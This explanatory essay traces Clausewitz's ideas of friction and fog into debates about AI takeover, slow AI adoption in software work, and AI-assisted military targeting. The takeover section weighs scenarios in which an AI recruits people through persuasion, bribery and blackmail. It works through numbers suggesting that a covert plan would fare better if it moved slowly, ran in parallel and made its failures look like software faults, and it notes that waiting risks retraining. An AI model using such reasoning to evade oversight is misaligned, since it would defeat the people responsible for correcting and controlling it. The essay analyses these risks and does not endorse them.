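# Clausewitz's fog and friction in arguments about AI takeover, deployment and military command

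## What Clausewitz meant by friction and fog

In military theory, friction means everything that makes real war harder than war on paper. The idea comes from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who served in the Napoleonic Wars. It usually appears with the "fog of war", which means uncertainty about one's own side, the enemy and the situation. Both terms now figure in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some writers expect friction to spoil an AI system's plan to seize power, or to slow the spread of AI through the economy. Others worry that AI will add to the confusion of war and speed up escalation. How far Clausewitz supports either group depends on what he wrote, which "fog and friction" summarizes poorly.

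Samuels (2020), in *The "Finely-Honed Blade"*, counts at least 36 occasions on which Clausewitz came under fire. He spent most of his last twelve years on his main book, *On War*, and died with only its first chapter finished to his satisfaction. His widow Marie published the manuscript in 1832. Bassford, in *Clausewitz and His Works*, dates the book's hold on American military thinking to the years after Vietnam, when the Naval, Air and Army War Colleges adopted it in turn between 1976 and 1981. The text's unfinished state matters here because Clausewitz used "friction" in two senses and never sorted them out.

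### An accumulation of small obstacles

Clausewitz devotes Chapter 7 of Book I of *On War* to friction, and his first example is a civilian journey. Towards evening, a traveller expects to cover his last two stages easily, four or five leagues by post-horse on a main road. At the last station but one, he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then he meets hills, poor roads and a dark night, and he is glad to reach the next station at all, even though the lodgings are miserable.

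None of these obstacles would have mattered much alone. They mattered because they added up, and partly because one delay worsens the next, since a man who waits an hour for horses meets the bad road in the dark. If a plan has a hundred steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of going right, the whole plan has about a 37% chance of going right. Clausewitz offered no such figures, and in real plans failures make other failures more likely, while slack in the timetable absorbs some of them.

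Clausewitz argues that a battalion is always made up of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. In theory, the commander is responsible for carrying out an order, and discipline makes his men act as one. Danger and physical strain make delays much worse. Unlike friction in a machine, which is limited to a few points, friction in an army occurs everywhere and is subject to chance, such as the weather. Fog can hide the enemy or keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and bog down the cavalry.

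Clausewitz stops there, saying that whole volumes would not exhaust the subject and that more examples might be tiresome. In an 1812 essay for the Prussian crown prince, he had likewise allowed that a complete list of the causes of friction might be impossible, but he named the main ones anyway, as Garard (2023) points out in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*. This is consistent, because a staff officer can name the kinds of thing that go wrong (mud, illness, a misread order) without knowing which of them will happen on a given morning, so he can leave a margin for friction in general but can't schedule around particular instances.

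In the chapter, Clausewitz compares action in war to walking in water, which makes every ordinary movement slow and clumsy rather than blocking the walker at any particular spot. He likens the theorist of war to a swimming teacher who teaches strokes on dry land and looks ridiculous to anyone who has forgotten about the water.

Some theorists did believe that war could be worked out on paper. In 1804 the Prussian writer Dietrich von Bülow claimed that success depended largely on the angle between two lines running from the ends of an army's base to its objective. If the angle was 90 degrees or more, he thought, victory was about as certain as anyone could reasonably expect. Clausewitz dismissed this as useless fantasy, according to *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts 1996). That study, by a former US Air Force officer, remains the most careful attempt to set out what the concept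 of friction includes.

### From a complaint about headquarters to "general friction"

The earliest known use of the term was much narrower. It appears in a letter Clausewitz wrote to his future wife from the field on 29 September 1806, less than three weeks before Napoleon's France destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. The Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. One of the chiefs of staff was his teacher Gerhard von Scharnhorst, whom Clausewitz described as "paralyzed by constant friction with the opinions of others." Friction here means resistance inside one's own organisation, which Watts calls "friction in the narrow sense."

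In a lecture of 1811, Clausewitz named two sources of friction: chance events and the difficulties that stop anyone from executing a precise plan accurately. His 1812 essay listed eight. Half of them concern information: poor knowledge of the enemy, rumour, uncertainty about one's own strength and position, and friendly troops' habit of exaggerating their difficulties. The others include supply, the gap between expectation and reality, and the fact that an army is never as strong as it looks on paper.

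In the eighth and last chapter of Book I of *On War*, Clausewitz says that danger, bodily effort, information and friction make war a resistant medium, and he groups their hindering effects as "a general friction". He therefore uses "friction" for both the whole and one of its four parts. An earlier chapter gives a slightly different list, with uncertainty in place of information and chance in place of friction.

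Watts set out to clear this up. He merged the two lists, which gave him five sources, and then went through the rest of the book for others. His reconstruction of general friction has eight:

1. danger, which impairs clear thought and effective action;
2. physical exertion, which does the same;
3. uncertain and imperfect information;
4. friction in the narrow sense, the resistance that arises among the many people and machines on one's own side;
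5. chance events that nobody can readily foresee;
6. physical and political limits on the use of force;
7. unpredictability that comes from the enemy's independent will;
8. a mismatch between the ends of a war and the means.

The first five closely follow the text of Book I, chapters 3 to 8. The last three are more of a stretch, and Watts grants that he has gone beyond the usual readings, towards what Clausewitz might have concluded had he lived to revise his work. His example of the eighth is Vietnam, where neither search-and-destroy operations nor the gradual bombing of the North suited the aim of building a South Vietnam that could defend itself. The revised edition of *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts 2004) added the trouble the United States was having in Iraq more than a year after major combat had ended.

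A government that picks the wrong means for its ends has made an error of policy, which is very different from Clausewitz's example of missing post-horses. If friction includes such errors, the claim that it will always be present becomes less informative. Watts's wide list is still useful, because a writer who appeals to friction must then say which of the eight sources is at work. Watts also observes that all eight, even chance, ultimately involve things that affect people's ability to think clearly and act effectively, and that none is mechanical.

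### Fog

Book I, chapter 3 of *On War* describes war as the realm of uncertainty, where three quarters of the factors on which action is based are "wrapped in a ..." Clausewitz never used the phrase "fog of war," but most people who credit him with it are drawing on this sentence.

In "On War Without the Fog" (Military Review, 2001), Eugenia Kiesling, a historian at the US Military Academy, counted four uses of the word "fog" in the standard English translation of On War. Two refer to the weather, and one is part of a comparison with twilight, in which things look grotesque and larger than they are. Only the sentence in chapter 3 uses fog to mean the ambiguity of war, and Clausewitz then turns immediately to the character of the commander. The word does not appear in his chapter on intelligence, where the image would have fitted best.

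In chapter 8, Clausewitz uses the image of a dark room rather than fog. The pupil widens to take in what little light there is, and the eye gradually makes out objects. An experienced soldier adjusts to war in much the same way, while a novice sees only darkness. Kiesling's explanation is that people can get used to the dark but can't learn to see better in fog, so fog would have been the wrong image for Clausewitz's view that experience helps.

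Kiesling thinks the word counts matter because writers who pair "fog and friction" reduce friction to physical hindrance and fog to a shortage of good intelligence, leaving out fear and exhaustion. The only part of the commander's mental burden that remains is the part better sensors might relieve, and she suspects that this helps explain the pairing's appeal in an age that expected technology to lift the fog. In Clausewitz's own scheme, uncertainty is one ingredient of general friction, mixed up with the rest. A tired and frightened commander misreads a report that a rested one would have read correctly, and a more accurate report fixes only some of that.

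Kiesling still calls uncertainty central to Clausewitz's argument. "Fog of war" also remains a usable name for uncertainty, as long as readers don't take it for a separate force that intelligence could remove, with friction left as an engineering problem.

### What friction does not rule out

The traveller reaches the station late and uncomfortable, but he does reach it, and nothing in the chapter suggests that friction makes action impossible. A powerful iron will overcomes friction, Clausewitz writes, but in crushing the obstacles it also wears out the machine. He says that the general most overawed by friction is certainly not the best, and that many experienced officers are over-anxious in this way. A general needs to know about friction so that he can overcome it where possible, and so that he does not expect a precision that friction makes impossible.

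Clausewitz thinks that only an army's habituation to war can reduce general friction, and that no general can supply this at once. Peacetime exercises are a weak substitute, but he wants them to include some of the real causes of friction so that officers practise judgment as well as drill. A soldier who has met something bewildering even once is half acquainted with it. He also advises states long at peace to hire foreign officers who have seen fighting, or to send some of their own to observe it.

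The historian Alan Beyerchen argued that Clausewitz saw war as nonlinear, meaning that small causes can have large effects and each side's options depend on what the other has just done, as in a wrestling match. A popular line of interpretation goes further, towards the view that friction makes planning pointless. Terence Holmes disagreed. In Holmes's reading, Clausewitz put planning near the centre of *On War*, and because the enemy will react, a plan has to predict those reactions and account for them. Friction makes any plan enormously hard to carry out, and the commander needs genius largely to carry it out despite that.

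Samuels reports that most later writers have sided with Beyerchen, at least on the claim that war is unknowable but not random. But one can accept that claim and still think Holmes is right about planning. In his 1812 essay, Clausewitz lists as the eighth source of friction the tendency to abandon well-thought-out plans under the vivid impressions of the battlefield. The familiar warning that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force comes from a later Prussian, Helmuth von Moltke. Samuels reads even Moltke as saying that commanders should plan and then not be surprised.

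### Relative friction

Friction hampers both sides in a war, so Watts argues that whether technology can reduce one side's total friction matters less than whether it can shift the balance of friction between opponents. He judges that the winners of the 1991 Gulf War met friction not appreciably different in scope or magnitude from what the Germans met when they conquered France in 1940. Both won quickly, against enemies who faced more friction than they did.

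*On War* contains a trace of this comparative thinking. Clausewitz says that peacetime exercises are feeble compared with real war, but not compared with the training of armies that practise only mechanical routine. He hardly discusses the other way to shift the balance, which is to make the enemy's friction worse. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned theorist, complained about this for years in his briefings and in the margins of his copy of the book, where he asked "why not magnify friction for the adversary commanders?" Watts thinks Boyd was right, except that the text contains a few passing hints of the idea.

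Garard imagines Clausewitz answering that a commander who is unsure of the state of his own force can hardly know the enemy's well enough to manipulate it, so he should attend to his own side first. That explains the emphasis but doesn't fully answer the complaint, since a commander can add to the enemy's confusion by cutting a telephone line or attacking at night, without a subtle understanding of how the enemy thinks.

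Clausewitz valued settled method in the lower ranks because it makes an army run more easily. Boyd also pointed out, in a recorded briefing that Samuels quotes, that routine makes an army predictable, so it lowers the opponent's friction as well as the army's own.

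## Friction as an argument against AI takeover and fast deployment

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. In many takeover stories, the AI has no body and gets its way by manipulating people over the internet. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus's 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, draws on Clausewitz to argue that these stories leave out most of what would go wrong for the AI.

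### A mastermind that needs other people

Elkus begins with a scenario from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, in which an AI recruits helpers by persuasion, bribery and blackmail until it can threaten cities through rogue officers with access to nuclear weapons. Elkus points out that the AI depends on people at every step because it can't perform any physical action itself. People have their own interests, lie, behave unpredictably, and sometimes act against their own good. A plan that relies on them should therefore meet friction, which he defines broadly as the way the world pushes back when we push forward. In takeover stories, though, only the humans meet friction, and their greed and gullibility only ever help the AI.

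His main example is Vladimir Putin's plan for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned largely alone and in secret, and relied on his secret services to tell him who would collaborate and who would fight. Much of the damage to the plan came from his own side, before the Ukrainians had done anything. Informants told spies what the spies wanted to hear, the spies did the same for senior officers, and so on up to Putin, whom nobody dared contradict.

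Elkus also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who collude to trigger price surges in the software that manages them, and the fake users and clicks that would mislead any AI trying to learn about people from internet data. His last example is the failure of American public health bodies to get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, a far easier task than conquering humanity.

The mask example is the weakest of these. Health officials needed most of the population to cooperate. Ritchie's AI also relies on a vast network of helpers, but it can withstand many refusals as long as enough people in positions of trust give in. The Putin example is better, but it also gives reason for concern. His plan failed and a long and terrible war followed anyway, so a failed takeover attempt could still kill a great many people.

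Elkus concedes that his objections don't "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios. He complains that the scenarios are bad science fiction, in which human nature always works in the machine's favour. That is a fair criticism of the stories, but it doesn't show how likely a takeover is.

### The smoothness of *AI 2027*

Someone who expects a takeover has made a similar criticism. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass humans. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill nearly everyone. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post in a series where researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give their own views, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth".

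The post's author blames the scenario's method, which was to pick the most plausible next event at each step. Any particular shock, such as a war over Taiwan or a steep tariff on AI chips, is unlikely at any given step, so the method leaves them all out, even though at least one is almost certain to happen. Shocks can also delay AI by more than they can speed it up. This is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take, and the author makes the point without referring to Clausewitz.

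But the author reaches a very different conclusion from Elkus. In the author's single most likely scenario, humans still lose control around the end of 2027 or in 2028. Allowing for shocks delays the median to about 2030 or 2031.

### Twenty steps

Invented numbers can illustrate what it would take for friction to stop a takeover and not merely delay it. Suppose a plan has twenty independent steps, each with a 95% chance of working. If any failure is fatal, the plan works 36% of the time. If each step can be retried once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens once in 400 cases, and the plan works 95% of the time. If retries are allowed but half of all failures expose the plan and end it, the plan works 59% of the time.

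The 95% figure assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first. If the retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt, as it would for a planner whose informants keep lying, retrying adds nothing and the plan's chance of success falls back to 36%. Shared causes can also help the planner. If all twenty steps depend only on whether a stolen password works, and it works 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 95% of the time even without retries.

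An AI might also pursue many plans at once and drop the ones that stall, whereas a human army needs a plan simple enough for thousands of people to follow. Three independent copies of the twenty-step plan, without retries, give a 74% chance that at least one works. But secrecy matters even more when several plans are running. If half of the failed plans are discovered, and each discovery stops the other two plans in time, the chance drops to 28%, which is lower than for a single plan.

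So a patient AI would do better to move slowly and covertly, starting with steps whose failure would look like an ordinary software fault. But waiting is risky, because the developer may retrain or replace the AI in the meantime. Elkus's argument also applies much less to a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another because the AI is useful. That process doesn't depend on tricking anyone into a conspiracy, so friction has less to disrupt.

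### Which kinds of friction would an AI meet?

Of the eight sources of friction that Watts drew from *On War*, danger and physical exertion would matter least to an AI attempting a takeover, because a program doesn't get scared or tired. Its human accomplices still would, and a scared one may confess. Even so, the sceptic's argument is somewhat weaker against an AI, because Watts traced all eight sources to their effects on human thought and action.

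An AI would still have to act on uncertain information. It can read far more than a general's staff can, but that doesn't help much if the reports are false. Chance could still disrupt its plans, for example if a data centre loses power or the one engineer with the right access goes on holiday. The opponent would also still have an independent will. People who notice a threat change their behaviour, and an AI can't discover a decision that nobody has made yet, however intelligent it is.

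The dependence on accomplices that Elkus describes is friction in the narrow sense of resistance within one's own organisation. An AI might meet it even without human helpers. The MIRI post predicts that large groups of AI workers will suffer from managerial bloat, with more and more computing power going into combining their work. It also predicts that some of them will start subverting others because of something in the text they are processing.

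Physical limits would constrain any machine that needs chips, electricity and factories. Political limits, such as what voters will accept, would matter mainly while the AI still needed permission. The last source of friction is a mismatch between ends and means, and nobody knows how often an AI much more capable than people would make that mistake.

### How well can AI persuade people?

Elkus mainly emphasizes how hard it is to get other people to do what one wants, and claims that intelligence doesn't make anyone better at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of this claim in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI arguing for it, and then rated it again. The AI systems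 moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and stood to win cash bonuses.

In the last experiment, an AI competed with professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. This is evidence against a claim that Elkus treats as almost obvious.

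The AI averaged 294 words per reply and began replying in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. About four and a half months later, the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. Among people re-surveyed after five to ten months, its effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

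People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a covert campaign. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Users can decline that kind of conversation, so the researchers think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

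The results are mixed evidence on takeover. An effect that fades within months would do little to hold a conspiracy together, but it may be enough to get someone to open a door once. Neither team asked anyone to betray an employer, and neither tested bribery or blackmail, which are central to Ritchie's story. Average effects are also a poor guide to the rare person who would go along. If an AI approaches 5,000 people and one in a thousand agrees to help, it gains about five accomplices. But if each of the others has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reports it is below 1%.

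Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every political campaign and intelligence agency can already use these models, but finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander reports that the team weakly predicted superhuman persuasion, but says the scenario would change little if it were impossible.

### Defenders with AI of their own

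Friction would hamper the people trying to stop a takeover as well as the AI attempting it, so what matters is which side it hampers more. The MIRI post predicts a messier world than the one in *AI 2027*, but much of the mess is on the human side: poor information security, little concern for safety, and international talks that break down for stupid reasons. Adding this kind of friction makes the scenario more realistic but no safer.

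Defenders may also have AI, however. Elkus briefly notes that a scheming machine would face humans equipped with deceptive machines of their own. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, develops the idea in detail in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), though he does not refer to Clausewitz. He objects that in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were.

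In the scenario's deadly ending, the AI secretly infects most of humanity with engineered germs and then triggers them. Buterin replies that better air filtering, tests that detect an infection within hours, and stronger immune defences might together cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of ten to twenty. These measures needn't work perfectly, because a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have a loyal AI that checks what they are told, even if it is somewhat less capable than the AI persuading them.

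Buterin calls his arguments speculative and says they hold only if local authorities control physical security and the attacker can neither hack every defence at once nor control what everyone reads and hears. He also accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead.

Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead the leader would be. Alexander puts the best openly available models a year or two behind the leading companies' and expects the jump to superintelligence to take about as long. On that timeline, when the leaders' systems passed human level, the open models would be only somewhat better than the best of 2025 and could not check them. The MIRI post predicts that rival laboratories will be less than two months behind, which is better for Buterin's argument, provided the rivals' systems side with humans.

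### Friction in offices and software firms

Clausewitz also appears in arguments that AI will spread slowly through the economy. *Friction, or, Why AI Will Not Replace White-Collar Jobs* retells his story of the traveller and the post-horses, then distinguishes tasks from jobs. Summarising a document is a task, while a job also includes knowing who needs the summary and why. It argues that AI will struggle with jobs because company data sits in a tangle of old systems that employees hold together, and because much office work consists of handling exceptions.

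Hillel Wayne's *Software Friction* (2024) applies Clausewitz to programming projects, though not to AI. Wayne argues that two setbacks are more than twice as bad as one, because coping with the first uses up the slack that would have absorbed the second. His remedies include shorter projects, spare capacity and automation, but he warns that automated processes have their own bugs and that people forget how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues from the history of earlier technologies that AI will spread slowly. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because people and institutions change slowly.

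Software is a good place to check these claims, since programmers took up AI early and their work leaves records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using every generation of tools raised the number of commits, or saved bundles of changes, by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*, adds that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software directly.

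Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of such a model, with equal weights, is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

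where $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is human review and $Y$ is finished output, all starting at 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. An infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%.

This friction occurs at a known place, so an organisation can do something about it. Clausewitz contrasted this kind of friction, which is found in machines, with the friction in an army. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output in June 2025, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). Output per developer did double, but only in the tenth month. The paper's main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The gain was small and uncertain in the company's older code, as one would expect from the white-collar essay.

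Human reviewers couldn't keep up, so the company let much of the work bypass them. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is weak evidence about quality because many defects don't lead to reversals, and the company was an unusually favourable setting for AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review of public AI code generally declines as signs of automation increase, although the gap between AI-written and other changes disappears when the data are weighted by contributor.

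The doubling at one company is compatible with the 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues found that pull requests rose by a factor of 2.5, but the gains shrank in later stages. In the four app marketplaces they studied, the number of new apps rose but total use did not. This evidence supports slow diffusion in the area where AI is most advanced, at least for finished products that people use.

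### A takeover that starts inside an AI company

Slow diffusion does not rule out a sudden takeover. Alexander separates bottlenecks to AI progress from bottlenecks to automating the economy, such as old office systems and cautious regulators. An AI company that uses its own systems to improve its next ones can avoid most of the second kind, because the work happens on its own computers and it may not release the results. There would then be a data centre full of superintelligent systems in a world that otherwise looks much the same as before.

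AI research also has friction, because new ideas need experiments and experiments need scarce computing power. Alexander accepts this but thinks many small improvements would compound, partly because most of the AI researchers the team surveyed said AI helpers would speed up their work somewhat even without extra computing power. The MIRI post's author expects tighter bottlenecks and a slightly slower pace. Measurements of app downloads can't settle this disagreement, because they concern a later stage of a different process.

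Friction applies again once an AI needs robots and factories. Alexander cites Willow Run as a precedent, an American bomber plant that was producing a plane an hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence completes a comparable transformation in one year, a pace about which Alexander himself is sceptical.

Slow diffusion could also make a takeover easier. Buterin's defences depend on sensors, filters and loyal AI assistants reaching ordinary buildings and people, and the habits that keep AI out of offices would delay those too. He answers that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some lamps and filters. This holds only if people let the second-strongest AI install them, and the strongest might build its factories without permission.

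The friction most likely to expose a takeover early comes from people inside the company who read the AI's code and ask why it did something odd. A company in a hurry also has more reason to remove this friction than any other. At the ordinary software firm that He and colleagues studied, about a third of changes had no human review by April 2026.

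## Whether information technology, and now AI, clears the fog of war

Armed forces have been trying to reduce friction with computers for decades. In the 1990s, many American officers and analysts believed that sensors, networks and precision weapons were transforming war, a thesis known as the Revolution in Military Affairs. Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that linking sensors and weapons, most of which already existed, would let commanders detect, track and classify nearly everything of military relevance that moved inside a box some 200 nautical miles (370 km) on a side. In a 1993 study, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expected almost perfect information and hoped to deny it entirely to the enemy.

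Owens's claim was about objects. A sensor can follow a lorry for 300 km without revealing what orders the driver has.

### The Gulf War and the fall of France

Watts tested such claims against the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Some of the evidence supported Owens. One night in January, a radar aircraft spotted at least two Iraqi brigades moving south through Kuwait, and coalition aircraft stopped them before they reached the Saudi border.

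The coalition did much worse against Iraq's nuclear programme. In the last days of the war, American intelligence listed eight nuclear targets, but inspectors later found some 39 facilities at 19 locations. Coalition pilots had laser-guided bombs but didn't know where many of these facilities were. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, the Iraqis had switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, which did not require a large, vulnerable reactor. They had also dispersed the work and built decoys.

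The coalition also lost track of its own forces. By the fourth day of the ground offensive, its commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, did not know where his leading units were. One of his corps had halted on the first night, though he had not intended it to. His ground commanders expected the Iraqis to stand and fight, but the Iraqis began withdrawing on the second night. About 840 Iraqi tanks were still outside coalition control when the fighting stopped.

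To compare this with Germany's conquest of France in 1940, Watts needed a measure of how much more friction the losers faced than the winners. He knew of none, so he proposed two rough ones. The first was the time each side took to decide and respond. By this measure, the Germans were like a chess player who gets two moves for each of the opponent's, and the coalition's advantage in 1991 was perhaps slightly larger. The second was the number of workable options each side had left. That gap may have been smaller in the first three weeks of the 1991 war than in 1940. In both wars, the winners' own friction let a large enemy force escape. In 1940, 338,000 Allied troops escaped from Dunkirk.

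Watts presents the comparison as informed speculation. It is good evidence that a side with excellent sensors can still be badly wrong about the enemy. It can't show that friction stayed constant for fifty years, because he picked two similar campaigns, both lopsided victories, and drew his measures from them.

### Pilots who never saw the attacker

Watts has better data on air combat. Second World War fighter pilots estimated that 80 or 90% of the people shot down never saw their attacker. American analysts later reconstructed the air battles over Vietnam, where US crews fought about 600 engagements between 1965 and 1973. They found that over 80% of the downed crews on both sides had noticed the attack too late or not at all. These crews lacked what pilots call "situation awareness", which means knowing where everyone is, what they are doing and where they will be in the next few seconds.

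Missiles that could hit a target beyond visual range might have made this matter less. The US military tested the idea over Nevada in the late 1970s. In 360 valid engagements, F-15s and F-14s flew against smaller F-5Es that stood in for Soviet fighters. The planners varied the number of aircraft on each side and which side had help from ground radar. One of the analysts judged that human interactions influenced the results five times as much as these variables did.

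Pilots in that test had to identify a target by eye before firing, which removed much of the long-range missile's advantage. A later test, begun in 1981, ran more than 1,200 engagements in flight simulators. It gave one side a new radar-guided missile and dropped the identification rule in half of the standard trials. The better-equipped side did better overall, but situation awareness was still the most important single factor.

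In trials in 1993 and 1994, the Air Force gave some F-15 pilots a data link that showed which aircraft were friendly or hostile and which targets their colleagues had chosen. These pilots beat their opponents by four to one or better, although the opponents flew essentially the same combination of fighters and radar aircraft that had shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without loss in 1991. So information technology can give one side a large advantage in relative friction, at least in a small fight where everyone knows what counts as a target.

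Watts expected this advantage to disappear once both sides had the link, because the result would again depend on which pilots made better use of the data. He assumed that people would sort the data. If AI does it, the result depends partly on whose AI is better and which side is better at fooling the other's AI.

### Quick strikes and long wars

The Revolution in Military Affairs helped American forces much less once the enemy's tanks and aircraft were gone. They took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, then spent years fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. They also controlled the air over Afghanistan, but this did not prevent mistaken strikes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike on misidentified people that killed ten civilians, seven of them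 children.

In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, the United States used AI to help choose targets on a large scale. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Watts lists this kind of mismatch between ends and means as a source of friction, and better targeting does not correct it.

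### What AI changes in a headquarters

The case for AI in command starts with the volume of reports, which staff officers need time and people to collect, compare and pass on. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines drone video, satellite images and other data in one program where staff also plan strikes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the system as condensing hours or days of work into minutes.

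Anthony Pfaff, a researcher at the US Army War College, says that AI let the office that coordinates artillery and air strikes for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps do with 20 people what had taken far more during the Iraq War. A smaller staff should also mean less friction in the narrow sense, since fewer people have to pass messages to one another.

But Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, thinks speed matters less than how AI moves the human's work from assembling the picture to judging it. He imagines sensors that detect armoured vehicles too spread out for defence and too irregularly placed for attack. The staff suspect a feint, or perhaps a hidden air-defence battery, and have the model look for radio signals and supply traffic that would fit either. The model revises its assessment as more evidence comes in.

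Pfaff recognizes that a machine's output may be hard to judge. An officer can check the image when software labels something a tank, but has nothing to compare a recommended plan with in advance, and a plan that fails may still have been the best one available. He therefore wants armies to evaluate the whole arrangement of people, data and software by how well it suits its surroundings and whether its decisions improve with feedback, but in war that feedback often comes late or not at all.

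When software assembles the picture, officers can also lose their sense of how reliable it is. An officer who has spent a week piecing together reports on a site knows which of them are shaky, but one who receives the finished picture won't know unless the software shows the uncertainty, as Pfaff says it should.

### How the machine's picture goes wrong

Some errors come from poor recognition. According to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but even perfect recognition of a building would not help if the file on it were ten years old, and the output might look just as certain.

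A language model's opacity makes such errors harder to find. A commander can ask an analyst which photograph she relied on and how old it was. The commander can put the same question to a language model, but the answer may not describe how the model reached its recommendation.

Enemies can also cause errors on purpose. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that his side hits fewer than half of its targets with automatic targeting because they are camouflaged. Copies of a model are likely to share its weaknesses, so a disguise that fools one copy may fool the others.

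A further danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Particle News, a news aggregator, relays researchers' warnings that this bias can hide errors even when the software does its own narrow task well. Suppose, for illustration, that software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Reviewers who check every target and catch 80% of the errors let ten through. If they check only one target in ten that carefully and accept the rest, 46 get through. If they check every target against the same faulty record the software used, all 50 get through. Checking more targets would help in the second case, but in the third the reviewers need a different source of information.

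Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen made a more basic objection in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, a 2023 article in the Journal of Strategic Studies. They argued that command requires abduction, or inference to the best explanation, in which a commander sees a few odd facts and works out what would account for them. Machine learning uses induction, which generalises from data, and they held that no amount of extra data or computing power would make it capable of abduction.

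Their argument was about narrow AI, such as a system trained only to recognise vehicles, and it is hard to defend for the general-purpose models of 2026. When one of these models debugs a program, it proposes a cause for the fault, tests it, and proposes another if the test fails. That is abduction in any ordinary sense, even though the model learned to do it from data. Pfaff regards support for abductive reasoning as one of AI's main benefits to a commander.

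A weaker version of the objection still has force. A programmer can usually test an explanation within minutes, but a commander may never learn what the enemy intended, and the enemy is trying to make the wrong explanation look like the best one. This makes it hard to train a model for command and to know whether the training worked, and it also makes it hard to train generals.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

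Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind these tools, began using AI to find people and vehicles in surveillance video in 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes Maven's part in the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who says he was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was in it.

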